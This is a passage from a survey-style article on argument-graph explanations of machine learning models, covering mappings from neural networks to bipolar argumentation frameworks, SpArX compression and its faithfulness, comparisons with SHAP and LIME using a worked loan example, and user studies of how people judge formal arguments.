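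Whether a link is a support or an attack can also depend on the verdict. Rago also describes a related method for summarising film reviews, in which the arguments are a film and its parts, such as the acting and the script. If reviewers liked the film, good acting supports that verdict and a poor script attacks it. If they disliked the film, the poor script supports the verdict and the good acting attacks it. "Support" here means agreement with the verdict, so a reader who took it to mean "makes the film better" would misread the graphs of disliked films.

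The graphs that Timmer and colleagues (2017) derived from Bayesian networks contain even less information. Each variable in such a network has a *Markov blanket*, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects (if the arrows represent causes). Once these are known, no other variable gives further information about it. Timmer and colleagues use the blankets to build a graph that contains only supports. Suppose a bank error and a low income can each cause a missed payment. Low income is then in the blanket of bank error, because once we know about the missed payment, learning of a low income makes a bank error less likely. An arrow between them in the graph shows that income is relevant to the bank's fault, but not that a low income counts against it.

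Emanuele Albini and colleagues turned this worry into a formal requirement, *descriptive accuracy*, in a 2023 paper on probabilistic classifiers. An explanation meets it if its contents correspond to how the model works. The strictest version applies to attacks and supports, so if a graph shows a stable income supporting the loan, a stable income has to raise the probability of the loan inside the classifier. Rago credits their method with notable gains in faithfulness. The requirement applies only to what a graph includes, so a graph that left out half of the classifier's reasons could still pass.

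### A neural network as an exact graph

A multilayer perceptron consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives from the previous layer by learned weights, adds them up, adds a learned constant called a *bias*, and passes the total through an activation function. Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, shows that this is the same calculation as evaluating a QBAF whose arrows carry weights. As before, τ is the base score and σ the strength, and *w*(*y*, *x*) is the weight of the arrow from *y* to *x*:

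$$\sigma(x)=\varphi\Bigl(\ln\frac{\tau(x)}{1-\tau(x)}+\sum_{y}w(y,x)\,\sigma(y)\Bigr),\qquad \varphi(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function φ, known as the logistic function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The parts correspond as follows:

| Neural network | Argument graph |
|---|---|
| neuron | argument |
| the neuron's activation (its output value) | the argument's strength |
| connection with a positive weight | support |
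| connection with a negative weight | attack |
| bias θ | base score φ(θ) |
| value of an input feature, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 | base score of an input argument |

A bias can be any number, so φ is needed to convert it into a base score. A bias of 0 becomes a base score of 0.5, and a bias of −2 becomes about 0.12.

We apply the formula to the four loan arguments with their earlier base scores (0.5 for the loan *a*, 0.8 for the missed repayments *b*, 0.9 for the bank's fault *c* and 0.6 for the stable income *d*). With support weights of 1 and attack weights of −1, *b* falls from 0.8 to 0.62, *a* ends at 0.495, and the bank narrowly refuses the loan. With weights of 2 and −2, *b* falls to 0.40, *a* ends at 0.60, and the bank grants it. Both graphs have the same arrows, so a reader needs the weights as well as the base scores to work out the decision.

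Potyka also checks the formula against fourteen properties proposed for a good semantics. For example, an extra attacker can only weaken an argument, and an attacker and a supporter of equal strength cancel out. The formula satisfies thirteen of the properties, and it satisfies the last except when a base score is exactly 0 or 1. DF-QuAD, which was designed for argumentation, does slightly worse. So neural networks follow a rule that makes sense for arguments, though nobody designed them for that purpose. However, the proof covers only weights of 1 and −1. Weights in a trained network vary, so an attacker can easily outweigh a supporter of the same strength.

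The graph represents the network exactly, but Potyka concedes that it doesn't help much with understanding, because these networks "remain difficult to understand due to their size and density". For a network with 30 inputs, 20 hidden layers (those between input and output) of 100 neurons each, and one output, the graph has about 193,000 attacks and supports, one for each connection. Reading it would mean following the network's arithmetic with each neuron renamed as an argument. Potyka saw more promise in other uses of the mapping, such as learning the weights of a small argument graph from data.

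### Merging neurons

Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni's method *SpArX* (2023) shrinks the network before drawing the graph. Its name is short for "sparse argumentative explanations". It works in four steps:

1. Run a set of examples through the network and record how active each hidden neuron is on each of them.
2. Within each hidden layer, group the neurons whose activations are similar.
3. Replace each group with one neuron. Its bias and incoming weights are averages over the group, and each outgoing weight combines the group's connections to the same target.
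4. Translate the smaller network into a QBAF with Potyka's mapping.

Suppose two hidden neurons in the bank's network always have the same activation, and they are connected to the output with weights 1 and 2. When both are at 0.8, they contribute 0.8 + 1.6 = 2.4. A merged neuron at 0.8 with an outgoing weight of 3 contributes the same amount, so the merger doesn't change the output on examples where the activations match. Merging neurons whose activations are only similar introduces error.

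To measure that error, one compares the original network with the small one. Write $O_x(v)$ for the activation of output neuron *v* in the original network on example *x*, and $O'_x(v)$ for its activation in the small one. *Input-output unfaithfulness* is the sum of the squared differences:

$$\sum_{x}\sum_{v}\bigl(O_x(v)-O'_x(v)\bigr)^2$$

An explanation of one decision can give more weight to examples that resemble that case, as LIME does. *Structural unfaithfulness* sums the differences between each hidden neuron and the merged neuron that replaced it. Ayoobi and colleagues introduced this measure because two networks can give all the same answers but reach them differently.

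An illustration from Peacock, Mansi and colleagues, in *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, shows how far apart the two measures can be. A small network classifies an iris flower from four measurements. It has two neurons in its first hidden layer and three in its second, and SpArX merges each layer into a single neuron. These are the activations for one flower:

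| | Original network | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 0.83, 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Second hidden layer | 0.02, 0.00, 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Iris setosa | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Iris versicolor | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Iris virginica | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The outputs agree almost perfectly, with a squared error of about 0.0001. The hidden layers have a squared error of about 1.67, because in each layer the merger replaced one highly active neuron and its inactive neighbours with a neuron that is barely active. Both hidden arguments in the argument graph are therefore almost fully rejected, so the two species with strengths of 1.00 must get them almost entirely from their base scores. In the original network, a fully active neuron fed into all three outputs. This is an extreme compression of a tiny network, but it shows that checking only the outputs would not have revealed the mismatch in the hidden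 layers.

Rago reports that SpArX was more faithful than the methods it was compared with. Those included LIME, which has no hidden layers to compare, and a method that prunes connections. Being more faithful than other simplifications doesn't establish that a graph small enough to read is close to the network.

Deeper networks are harder to shrink because an error in one layer feeds into the next. Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, compress one layer at a time and recompute the activations before moving on, so that each merger can make up for errors in the one before. They tested this on a data set of 569 breast tumours with 30 measurements each, using a network of 20 hidden layers with 100 neurons each. Input-output unfaithfulness, which measures how far the small network's answers are from the original's, fell from 0.0131 under the original procedure to 0.0104 (about 21%). Structural unfaithfulness,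 which compares the networks' inner workings, fell only from 0.4342 to 0.4084 (about 6%).

### Which parts of the explanation survive?

The parts of the graph that a reader would look at can change even when the total error is low. To test this, Peacock and colleagues (2025) scored each argument by how sensitive the output is to its base score, and each attack or support by its average contribution to the output. They compared the scores before and after SpArX merged the neurons, averaging the original scores within each merged group. The table shows how many of the ten highest-scoring arguments and relations stayed in the top ten after SpArX compressed the network by 20% and by 80%.

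| Data set | Arguments, 20% | Arguments, 80% | Relations, 20% | Relations, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 58% | 73% | 28% | 39% |
| Diabetes | 82% | 59% | 25% | 49% |
| Cancer | 78% | 60% | 27% | 28% |
| COMPAS | 88% | 60% | 31% | 62% |

Most of the important arguments survived, but in most tests fewer than half of the important attacks and supports did. These relations tended to do better under heavier compression, perhaps because the top ten were then chosen from fewer relations. The table's results for arguments and relations aren't strictly comparable. Relation scores are slow to compute, so Peacock and colleagues tested relations on networks with only 2 to 10 neurons per hidden layer, compared with 10 to 100 for arguments. They also suggest that another way of averaging the scores might preserve more.

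This is awkward for argumentation in particular. An argument graph is supposed to add to a list of the most influential neurons by showing how one consideration bears on another, and in these tests those relations were the less reliable part.

Peacock and colleagues also searched the small graph for new weights that would produce a different output, then copied the changes to the original network by dividing each new weight among the connections that SpArX had merged. The copied changes produced the desired output in 2% to 21% of cases, depending on the data set and the compression. They usually moved the output in the right direction, so they were a useful starting point for a full search. But a reader who used the small graph to predict which weight changes would reverse a decision would usually be wrong about the original network.

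Greater compression makes the graph easier to read but less faithful. Kim and Lee measure how hard a graph is to read by its cognitive complexity, the product of the number of merged neurons in each hidden layer. This equals the number of routes from any one input to any one output. Two hidden layers of 100 neurons have 10,000 routes, and merging each layer into 10 reduces that to 100. The number grows quickly with depth, so 20 hidden layers with only five merged neurons each still have about 95 trillion routes. For a network that deep, a graph small enough to read in full would need nearly all its layers reduced to a single neuron, as in the iris example.

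### Selecting neurons instead of merging them

Another approach is to keep the network as it is and draw only part of it. In *Deep Argumentative Explanations*, Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2020) first choose a few layers that are likely to mean something to a person, such as the last layer of filters in an image classifier. (A filter is a group of neurons that looks for the same pattern all over an image or text.) They then draw relations between the chosen neurons or groups and present the result in a format that suits the user, such as a conversation. They describe LIME and SHAP as "flat" because those methods link inputs to outputs and skip the layers in between.

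The relations in these graphs depend on the input. A neuron supports another if its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection is positive, and attacks it if the product is negative. A neuron with an activation of −0.5 and a connection of weight −2 contributes +1, so it is a supporter despite the negative weight. Potyka avoids this complication by using activations between 0 and 1. Because the graphs are trees with the output at the root, a neuron that influences two others appears as two separate arguments.

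The strengths come from the network too. In one version, layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the prediction and passes it backwards, giving each neuron a share. Albini and colleagues require these shares to behave as argument strengths should for the task. They report that their explanations score well on their own fidelity test and take little compute. But for simplicity, their formal definitions leave out biases, which are the base scores in Potyka's mapping. In the merged iris network, the base scores accounted for almost the entire result.

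The approach scales better than merging because the graph needs only the layers that the researcher selects, but the researcher has to justify the selection. A graph that includes the last layer of filters but no earlier layers can show that a filter counted towards "dog" without showing what made the filter respond.

### Is a neuron an argument?

Potyka adopts Dung's abstract definition of an argument, under which a neuron qualifies, as would anything else connected by suitable arrows. The definition was never meant to capture what people recognise as an argument, which is a claim with reasons that somebody could dispute. "The bank caused the missed payments" is an argument in both senses, but a neuron labelled "Layer 2 Neuron 3" is an argument only in Dung's sense.

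Base scores raise a similar problem. Kim and Lee point out that a neuron initially has no merit of its own, because its parameters start as random numbers. Training then adjusts a bias together with all the other parameters, so its value makes sense only in relation to them. Nobody could justify giving a particular hidden neuron a base score of 0.12, whereas a bank manager could defend a base score of 0.8 for missed repayments.

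Researchers have tried to give neurons content that a person can recognise. SpArX can label a merged neuron with a word cloud of the input features that matter most to it. In the bank's network, a word cloud might show "income", "age" and "missed payments" in different sizes. From this the applicant can learn what the neuron responds to, but not what claim about her it represents or why that claim counts against the loan. Labels work better for text. Rago shows a graph in which a filter that responds to roughly military words attacks the classification of an article as "Business". Most readers would accept that as a reason, since an article full of military terms is less likely to be about business. However, the researcher inferred the label from the words that activated the filter, and the network may use the filter for something else on other articles.

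Image classifiers can be designed from the start to use recognisable parts of images. Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni (2024) describe prototypical-part learning, in which a network learns typical image patches for each class and classifies a new image by the patches it finds. Their classifier, ProtoArgNet, combines such patches with a perceptron and uses SpArX to turn the perceptron into a graph, which the user can make smaller or larger. An argument in this graph can refer to part of a picture. Kim and Lee class ProtoArgNet as an intrinsic method because its explanation depends on the classifier's design. It doesn't help explain networks that others have already trained.

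Rules could also serve as recognisable arguments. A 2019 method by Sendi and colleagues, which the Čyras survey lists as approximate, extracts rules from an ensemble of neural networks and then uses Dung-style argumentation over those rules to explain the outputs. An applicant could understand and dispute a rule such as "refuse if two payments were missed". But the rule summarises how the networks behave and isn't contained in any neuron, so the explanation is faithful only as far as the rules and the networks agree. Somebody has to measure that agreement on cases like hers before she can rely on the explanation.

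## What does an argument graph show that feature scores do not?

Feature attribution methods give each input a score for its effect on the output, which avoids the problem of deciding which neurons count as arguments. An applicant might read that her income raised her chances by 0.30 and her missed repayments lowered them by 0.22. Yin, Potyka and Toni (2023), who work on argumentation, grant in *Argument Attribution Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks (Technical Report)* that people find such scores easy to understand. Argument graphs are worth the extra effort only if they correctly show something that the scores leave out.

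### How LIME and SHAP produce their scores

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to a complicated one around a single case. It makes many altered copies of an applicant's file by switching some features off, and runs each copy through the bank's model. It then fits a weighted sum of the features to the results, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original. A penalty keeps the sum simple. The fitted weights are the feature scores.

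Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that LIME and five other methods all give explanations of the same form, a starting value plus one number for each feature that is present. They prove that only one set of numbers meets three requirements:

- **Local accuracy.** The starting value and the scores add up to the model's output.
- **Missingness.** A feature that is absent from the input scores 0.
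- **Consistency.** If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score doesn't fall.

These numbers are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), the players are the features and the winnings are the model's output. Write *N* for the set of all *n* features and *v*(*S*) for the output when only the features in *S* are known. The score of feature *i* is:

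$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The square brackets contain the change in output when *i* joins the features in *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. The score is the average change *i* makes over all orderings. When some features are unknown, SHAP uses the model's average output given the known ones. The starting value is the model's average prediction when nothing is known about the applicant.

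### The loan in scores

The same formula works on an argument graph if the arguments are the players and the strength of *a*, the loan, is the payoff. With the earlier base scores and DF-QuAD, *a* has a strength of 0.50 alone and 0.76 with the other three arguments. Those three can join in six orders, and this table shows how much each one changes the strength of *a* when it joins.

| Order of joining | *b*, missed repayments | *c*, bank's fault | *d*, stable income |
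|---|---|---|---|
| *b*, *c*, *d* | −0.40 | +0.36 | +0.30 |
| *b*, *d*, *c* | −0.40 | +0.36 | +0.30 |
| *d*, *b*, *c* | −0.40 | +0.36 | +0.30 |
| *c*, *b*, *d* | −0.04 | 0 | +0.30 |
| *c*, *d*, *b* | −0.04 | 0 | +0.30 |
| *d*, *c*, *b* | −0.04 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.22 | +0.18 | +0.30 |

The three averages add up to 0.26, the rise from 0.50 to 0.76. But the bank's fault doesn't add its average of 0.18 in any order. It adds 0.36 if the missed repayments are already in the graph and nothing if they aren't, because then there is no objection for it to counter.

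A reader who has only the scores can easily draw the wrong conclusion. If the bank had not been at fault, *a* would drop to 0.40 and the bank would refuse the loan, but subtracting 0.18 from 0.76 gives 0.58, which suggests approval. A clean repayment record would raise *a* to 0.80, but subtracting the −0.22 for the missed repayments suggests 0.98. Only the score for the applicant's income matches the change in *a* when that argument is removed.

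LIME gives different scores for the same facts. Suppose it tries all eight combinations of the three arguments, halves a combination's weight for each missing argument, and applies no penalty. The best fit starts at 0.34 and gives −0.16 to *b*, +0.24 to *c* and +0.30 to *d*. These add up to 0.72 instead of 0.76, so local accuracy fails. Lundberg and Lee show that one choice of weights makes the fit produce Shapley values exactly, and that LIME's own weights do not.

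The graph avoids this problem because its arrows run from *c* to *b* and from *b* to *a*, so readers can see that the bank's fault matters only as a reply to the missed repayments.

### Would interaction scores do the same job?

A defender of SHAP can reply that the fault lies in using one number per feature. Shapley interaction values also score pairs, by measuring how far the joint effect of two features differs from the sum of their separate effects. In the loan example, the pair *b* and *c* scores 0.36 and the other two pairs score 0. A short formula then gives the strength of *a* for every combination of arguments:

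$$\sigma(a)=0.5-0.4\,[b]+0.3\,[d]+0.36\,[b\text{ and }c]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if its arguments are all present and 0 otherwise. The ordinary Shapley values split the 0.36 equally between *b* and *c*, so *c* gets 0.18 and *b* gets −0.40 + 0.18 = −0.22. When the pair is listed separately, a reader can work out that *c* cancels most of *b*'s negative effect. Part of the graph's advantage therefore comes from showing interactions, which a method without arguments can also do.

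The graph still shows the direction of the relation, whereas the interaction score is the same for *b* with *c* as for *c* with *b*. The graph is also more compact when interactions involve more than two considerations. Ten considerations form 1,013 groups of two or more, while a graph of them might need only a dozen arrows.

But the arrows in an argument graph do not show every interaction between arguments. Under DF-QuAD, two supporters of the same argument each add less when the other is present, yet no arrow connects them. Only a reader who knows the formula would notice the interaction.

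Čyras and colleagues call SHAP "argumentative in spirit". A list of SHAP scores is in effect a one-layer graph, in which every feature directly supports or attacks the output. An argument graph adds further layers, in which reasons support or attack other reasons.

### Scores for arguments

Graphs can need scores as well. In a QBAF with dozens of arguments, a reader can't easily tell which of them matter. Yin, Potyka and Toni therefore score each argument by how fast the topic argument's strength changes as that argument's base score changes:

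$$\nabla_{x\to a}=\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon(a)-\sigma(a)}{\varepsilon}$$

Here σ<sub>ε</sub>(*a*) is the strength of *a* after the base score of *x* has moved by ε. The method is a gradient, like several that researchers use on neural networks, and the time it takes grows only in proportion to the number of arguments. A simpler method deletes the argument and records the change. In the loan graph, the three methods give these scores:

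| Method | *b*, missed repayments | *c*, bank's fault | *d*, stable income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | −0.04 | +0.36 | +0.30 |
| Gradient | −0.05 | +0.40 | +0.50 |
| Shapley value | −0.22 | +0.18 | +0.30 |

Deletion ranks the bank's fault highest, while gradients and Shapley values put the stable income first. Everything in this example is transparent and exact, so the rankings differ only because the methods measure different things. In their 2026 paper on contrastive explanations, Yin and colleagues recommend deletion for finding out what would happen without an argument, gradients for checking the effect of small changes, and Shapley values for dividing up the whole difference.

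Yin and colleagues (2023) state that the gradient exactly predicts the effect of setting an argument's base score to 0, provided that only one path leads from that argument to the topic. This works in the loan graph, where 0.6 × 0.50 gives the correct drop of 0.30 for *d*, because the base score of *a* is 0.5, which makes DF-QuAD equally sensitive to support and attack. With other base scores, the prediction can fail even with a single path. If the base score of *a* were 0.7, the gradient would predict a drop of 0.18 without the stable income, but the formula gives 0.21, because removing *d* leaves attack stronger than support.

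Yin and colleagues show that when an argument has several paths to the topic, even the sign of its score can mislead. They regard this as appropriate, since the argument's effect depends on the rest of the graph. The scores are therefore least dependable in tangled graphs, where readers need them most.

One of their case studies shows how scores and text can complement each other. A tweet reports that up to 20 people are hostages in a Sydney cafe, and seven replies agree or disagree with it or with each other. With every base score set to 0.5, the tweet's final score is 0.59 and the system classes it as true. The reply with the largest positive score, 0.375, is "yeah terrible". The one with the largest negative score, −0.4375, says that all reports say 13. The scores alone would identify these two replies as influential, but a reader needs the text to see that the system's best reason for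 believing the tweet is a remark that contains no evidence.

A single score per argument can also hide that argument's conflicting effects. Yin, Potyka and Toni (2024), in *Explaining Arguments' Strength*, describe a review that supports a film's famous actor and influential director but attacks its genre. The review's overall score is positive, although its attack on the genre lowers the film's rating. They therefore give each arrow, whether an attack or a support, its own Shapley value. In the loan graph, scoring arrows instead of arguments changes nothing, because each argument has only one outgoing arrow and removing it has the same effect on *a* as removing the argument.

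In their example with more than one route, the claim is that children learn foreign languages easily. The objection that children lack the necessary maturity attacks this claim directly, with a score of −0.108. It also attacks a supporting argument, that immersion helps children. The scores of the two relations on this indirect route add up to +0.088, because the immersion argument's support for the claim outweighs the objection's attack on that argument. Reading +0.088 as the objection's effect by this route would get the sign wrong, since the objection weakens the claim by both routes.

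Scores are almost essential for larger graphs. *Explaining Arguments' Strength* includes a fraud case with 47 relations, in which the claim "it is a fraud case" has a final strength of about 0.25 and the system rejects it. Twenty-nine relations raise the claim's strength and 18 lower it. The largest effect, −0.456, comes from an argument that attacks the claim directly. Finding that argument by eye among 47 arrows would be slow, and calculating its effect by hand would take even longer.

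### Known weaknesses of attribution

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and a related method, Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing at some of the tasks people use them for. These tasks include working out whether an applicant should raise or lower a feature to get a better result, and whether the model responds to a feature it ought to ignore.

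The proof uses the requirement that scores add up to the model's output minus its average over a comparison group, called the baseline. If a model uses only income, an applicant's income score is therefore her result minus the group's average. Suppose two banks use such models, and both models give her 0.6 and match each other for everyone with an income near hers. One bank is more generous to very high earners, so its average is 0.7 instead of 0.5. Her income score is −0.1 at that bank and +0.1 at the other, although a modest pay rise would have the same effect at both. Two models can also give her the same score but respond to a pay rise in opposite ways.

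The theorem covers the worst case and requires a flexible model such as a neural network. For linear models, the scores do describe how the model behaves. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found the problem in ordinary networks. They trained ten for each dataset and compared the scores with the effect of changing the features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both tasks. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as chance.

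The theorem doesn't cover most argument graphs, because their strengths don't have to add up in this way. If a graph includes a support from income to the loan only after a test shows that more income raises the score, the applicant can read the answer to their question directly from the graph, at least for the range tested. Other graphs still have part of the problem. Albini and colleagues' *Deep Argumentative Explanations* can take its strengths from layer-wise relevance propagation, which Lundberg and Lee count as one of the six methods with the same form as LIME. Layer-wise relevance propagation sets every neuron's reference value to zero, so those strengths depend on a baseline that the graph doesn't display.

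The choice of baseline can change an explanation even when the model stays the same. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose each extra £1,000 of income adds 0.01 to the result and an applicant earns £40,000. Her income scores +0.10 when compared with customers who average £30,000, but −0.10 when compared with customers who average £50,000. If she reads "income: −0.10", she might conclude that earning more would hurt her, when the score only means that she earns less than the comparison group's average.

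Correlated features cause a different problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Suppose a stable income and a long time in the same job almost always go together. One training run may produce a network that relies on income, and another an equally accurate network that relies on time in the job. Rankings that are faithful to each network must then differ, so using the same ranking for both would be wrong about at least one, unless it leaves open which of the two features matters more.

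Argument graphs of trained networks involve the same choice. If a graph represents each network accurately, its arrows and the reasons given to the applicant will change from one training run to the next. A graph that treats both features as supports without ranking them can stay the same, but it gives less information than the scores appear to.

LIME and SHAP can also be manipulated. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) cites research showing that explanation methods are fragile and open to deliberate interference. The usual versions run the model on artificial inputs, such as an applicant with her own income and somebody else's age. A dishonest bank could build a model that recognises such inputs and treats them fairly while discriminating against real applicants. The same trick would work on an argument graph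 whose arrows come from testing the model on artificial cases. It would be harder to use against a method like SpArX, which builds its graph from the network's weights and activations, but the auditor would need access to the network.

Dinu and colleagues also tested whether feature scores help people choose between models. They recruited 796 people online and showed each of them ten pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices. For each pair, participants saw bar charts of feature scores and picked the model they expected to be more accurate in the real world. Three groups saw scores from SHAP or from one of two simple linear models, ridge and lasso. A fourth group saw random scores, as a placebo. This table shows the share of correct choices. The sparse version of the data had eight extra features, most of them yes-or-no categories.

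| Data shown | SHAP | Lasso | Ridge | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 52.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% | 49.5% |
| Sparse | 69.5% | 54.3% | 46.7% | 60.2% |
| Both together | 61.6% | 54.2% | 50.9% | 54.8% |

SHAP beat the placebo by about 3 points on the dense data and 9 on the sparse data. The placebo's 60.2% may have come from people picking the model with the lower displayed error, which was the right answer in six of the ten sparse examples. Showing more or fewer features made no clear difference. Dinu and colleagues conclude that the explanations were only marginally useful and sometimes made decisions worse. Their participants were novices doing one task. The experiment didn't test argument graphs, so it gives no reason to expect that graphs would have done better.

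*Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) compares SHAP with a form of argument. A judge had to predict which action was preferable, using evidence from either SHAP or agents that argue for a decision. Seeing the six features with the highest Shapley values raised the judge's accuracy to about 70%, which was below its accuracy with the agents' evidence. This suggests that influence scores are a poor guide to which evidence will help somebody judge a decision. It doesn't show that the agents' evidence describes the decision-making system more faithfully than SHAP's does, and describing the system faithfully is what SHAP is meant to do.

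### Turning scores into arguments

Since SHAP already sorts features into those that count for an output and those that count against it, a designer could write an argument from each score. The loan scores would become "the bank's fault supports the loan", "a stable income supports the loan" and "missed repayments count against it". These arguments would repeat the flaw in the scores, because a bank's mistake is not in itself a reason to grant a loan. If an applicant with a clean record had also suffered from a bank's mistake, the graph would wrongly count it in her favour. To point the arrow from the bank's fault at the missed repayments instead, the designer would need the interaction between *b* and *c*, which the ordinary scores have averaged away.

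Other methods use argumentation to calculate the feature scores themselves. *Context-aware feature attribution through argumentation* (2023) treats each feature as an argument that supports, attacks or neutralises a prediction, and calculates the feature's importance within the argumentation framework, so the scores have a defined meaning. However, the method still produces one score per feature, and it explains models built in this way rather than a bank's existing network.

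*A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026) builds a graph whose arguments are feature values, such as "low income" or "two missed payments", joined by arrows for attack and support. It uses semi-stable semantics, which looks for an acceptable position that leaves as few arguments as possible undecided, meaning neither accepted nor rejected. The arrows can show how one feature bears on another, which ordinary SHAP scores can't. But the arguments come from values in a dataset, and two features can be related in the data without the model using that relation. A bank would have to test the arrows against its model before offering them to an applicant as the reasons for a refusal.

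Argumentation can also help choose between explanation methods. In *Clash of the Explainers* (2023), the arguments concern whether LIME or another method suits a particular situation. In one example, an estate agency values a customer's house at less than she expected. LIME might show that the number of balconies strongly influenced the price. The framework instead recommends counterfactual explanations, which show her versions of her house that would have reached the price she wanted. The arguments justify the choice of explainer, so they don't make the chosen explanation more faithful to the pricing model.

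### When is a graph the better explanation?

The graph is clearly better than feature scores for explaining systems that decide by argument. In the case-based method described earlier, the refused applicant lost because his case differed from a precedent that would have helped him. A list of scores for income, missed payments and bank error would leave out the order of objection and reply that produced the result. Scores are still useful as a guide to a large graph. The graph's advantage is smaller with argumentative language models, because it shows how the formula combined the base scores but not why the model assigned them.

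Exact mappings vary more in how useful they are. A nurse can see from the scheduling graphs that nobody has been assigned to a job, or that a swap would shorten the longest shift, and a score for each assignment would not show either as directly. An exact graph of a neural network contains everything that SHAP summarises, but in Potyka's example it has around 193,000 relations, which makes it useless to a loan applicant, who would learn more from eight scores, even flawed ones.

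Approximate graphs have no general advantage over scores, because both leave things out and a graph contains more claims that can be wrong. A SHAP score indicates how much income mattered, while a graph also includes an intermediate reason through which it mattered. In Peacock and colleagues' tests, compression preserved those intermediate relations least well. A graph is preferable when someone has checked its relations against the model for similar cases. If the applicant only wants to know whether a higher income would have got her the loan, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend something simpler than either kind of explanation, which is to run the model again with a higher income.

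## Do people understand argumentative explanations, and do they help?

An argument graph can describe a decision correctly and still be of little use to its reader. Researchers have run three kinds of experiment on this, and success in one is weak evidence of success in the others. The first compares people's judgements of arguments with the verdicts of a formal semantics. The second asks people to explain an accepted argument and compares their choices with the explanations that the theory defines. The third measures whether argumentative explanations improve people's understanding, trust or performance, which is what a loan applicant or her bank would most want to know.

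### Do people accept the arguments that the theory accepts?

In 2014 Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren, in *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, compared formal verdicts with the judgements of 161 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read one short text in which two fictional speakers contradict each other. The experimenters wrote the texts from sets of formal rules, so they knew which position the theory accepts. They used four topics, each in two versions:

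- **Base version.** There is a reason to prefer the second speaker. For example, a politician claims in a television debate that a region's citizens would be poorer if it became independent, and a financial expert presents a document showing that they would not. The theory accepts the expert's position.
- **Extended version.** A further argument puts the first speaker back in contention. The moderator mentions newer research that disputes the expert's document. The theory now settles on neither position, as in the loan case when the engineers dispute that the bank was at fault.

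Participants then chose the first speaker, the second speaker, or "cannot tell". This table shows how many gave the theory's answer.

| Topic | Base version: second speaker is right | Extended version: cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | 50% | 63% |
| Politics | 63% | 68% |
| Buying a used car | 68% | 52% |
| Romance | 69% | 16% |
| All topics | 62% | 48% |

Random guessing would give about 33%, so the theory predicted people's answers fairly well. Cerutti and colleagues report that a majority agreed with it in both versions. This slightly overstates the result for the extended version, where the percentages work out at 40 of 84 people, just under half. Those 40 chose "cannot tell", the most popular of the three answers.

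Responses to the romance text differed most from the prediction. In its extended version, 48% of people sided with the first speaker, 36% sided with the second, and few thought the matter undecided. Cerutti and colleagues suggest that people may be less willing to suspend judgement on a subjective, high-stakes matter such as love. Their other possible explanation is that the added argument attacked the preference for the second speaker differently from how the other texts did. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

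The base versions about weather, cars and romance are easier to compare because their formal rules differ only in the names, but people still treated them differently. For the weather, 45% said they couldn't tell who was right, and most of them gave reasons specific to the topic, such as that forecasts are "notoriously inaccurate". Most of those who couldn't decide about the car said they lacked information. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the second speaker was more trustworthy. The median was 6.5 for the car and 2 for the romance.

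These departures don't refute the semantics, because someone who distrusts all forecasts is in effect adding an argument to the graph and may be judging the larger graph correctly. But a system that bases its explanation on the original graph will then give her a conclusion she has good reason to reject.

Readers may also disagree about the arrows, which show how arguments relate. In *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, Polberg and Hunter (2017) showed people two invented dialogues about flu vaccines and collected 40 usable responses for each, from 69 people in total. In one dialogue, the first speaker claims that hospital staff don't need flu shots, and the second objects that staff are often exposed to the virus. The first replies that a mask is enough because the virus only travels through the air, and the second answers that it also spreads by touch. Another objection and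 reply follow. At each of five steps, participants rated their agreement with every statement, gave their reasons, and marked whether each statement was a reason for or against an earlier one, or was related to it in a way they couldn't specify.

Participants did not always see the links the experimenters intended, and sometimes they saw a link but could not classify it. They also marked many extra attacks, many of which match indirect conflicts in the graph. For example, "It also spreads by touch" bears on "staff don't need flu shots" only through two intermediate statements, but a reader could easily take it as a direct objection. Defence is the only positive relation an attack-only graph can represent, and some of the positive links participants saw went beyond it. Their agreement also varied more finely than the three labels *in*, *out* and *undecided* can capture.

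A reader may understand the whole argument graph and still not be persuaded. In the dialogue, the second speaker has answered both objections, so the claim that staff should have the shots is accepted under Dung's semantics. But Polberg and Hunter found that correct new information did not necessarily change people's beliefs, and that people relied on personal knowledge they didn't always disclose. They give the example of a doctor who wins the argument about smoking without persuading the patient to stop. Their study was exploratory, so they describe the results as indicative. Participants read the dialogues without a drawn graph, and showing one might prevent some of the misreadings.

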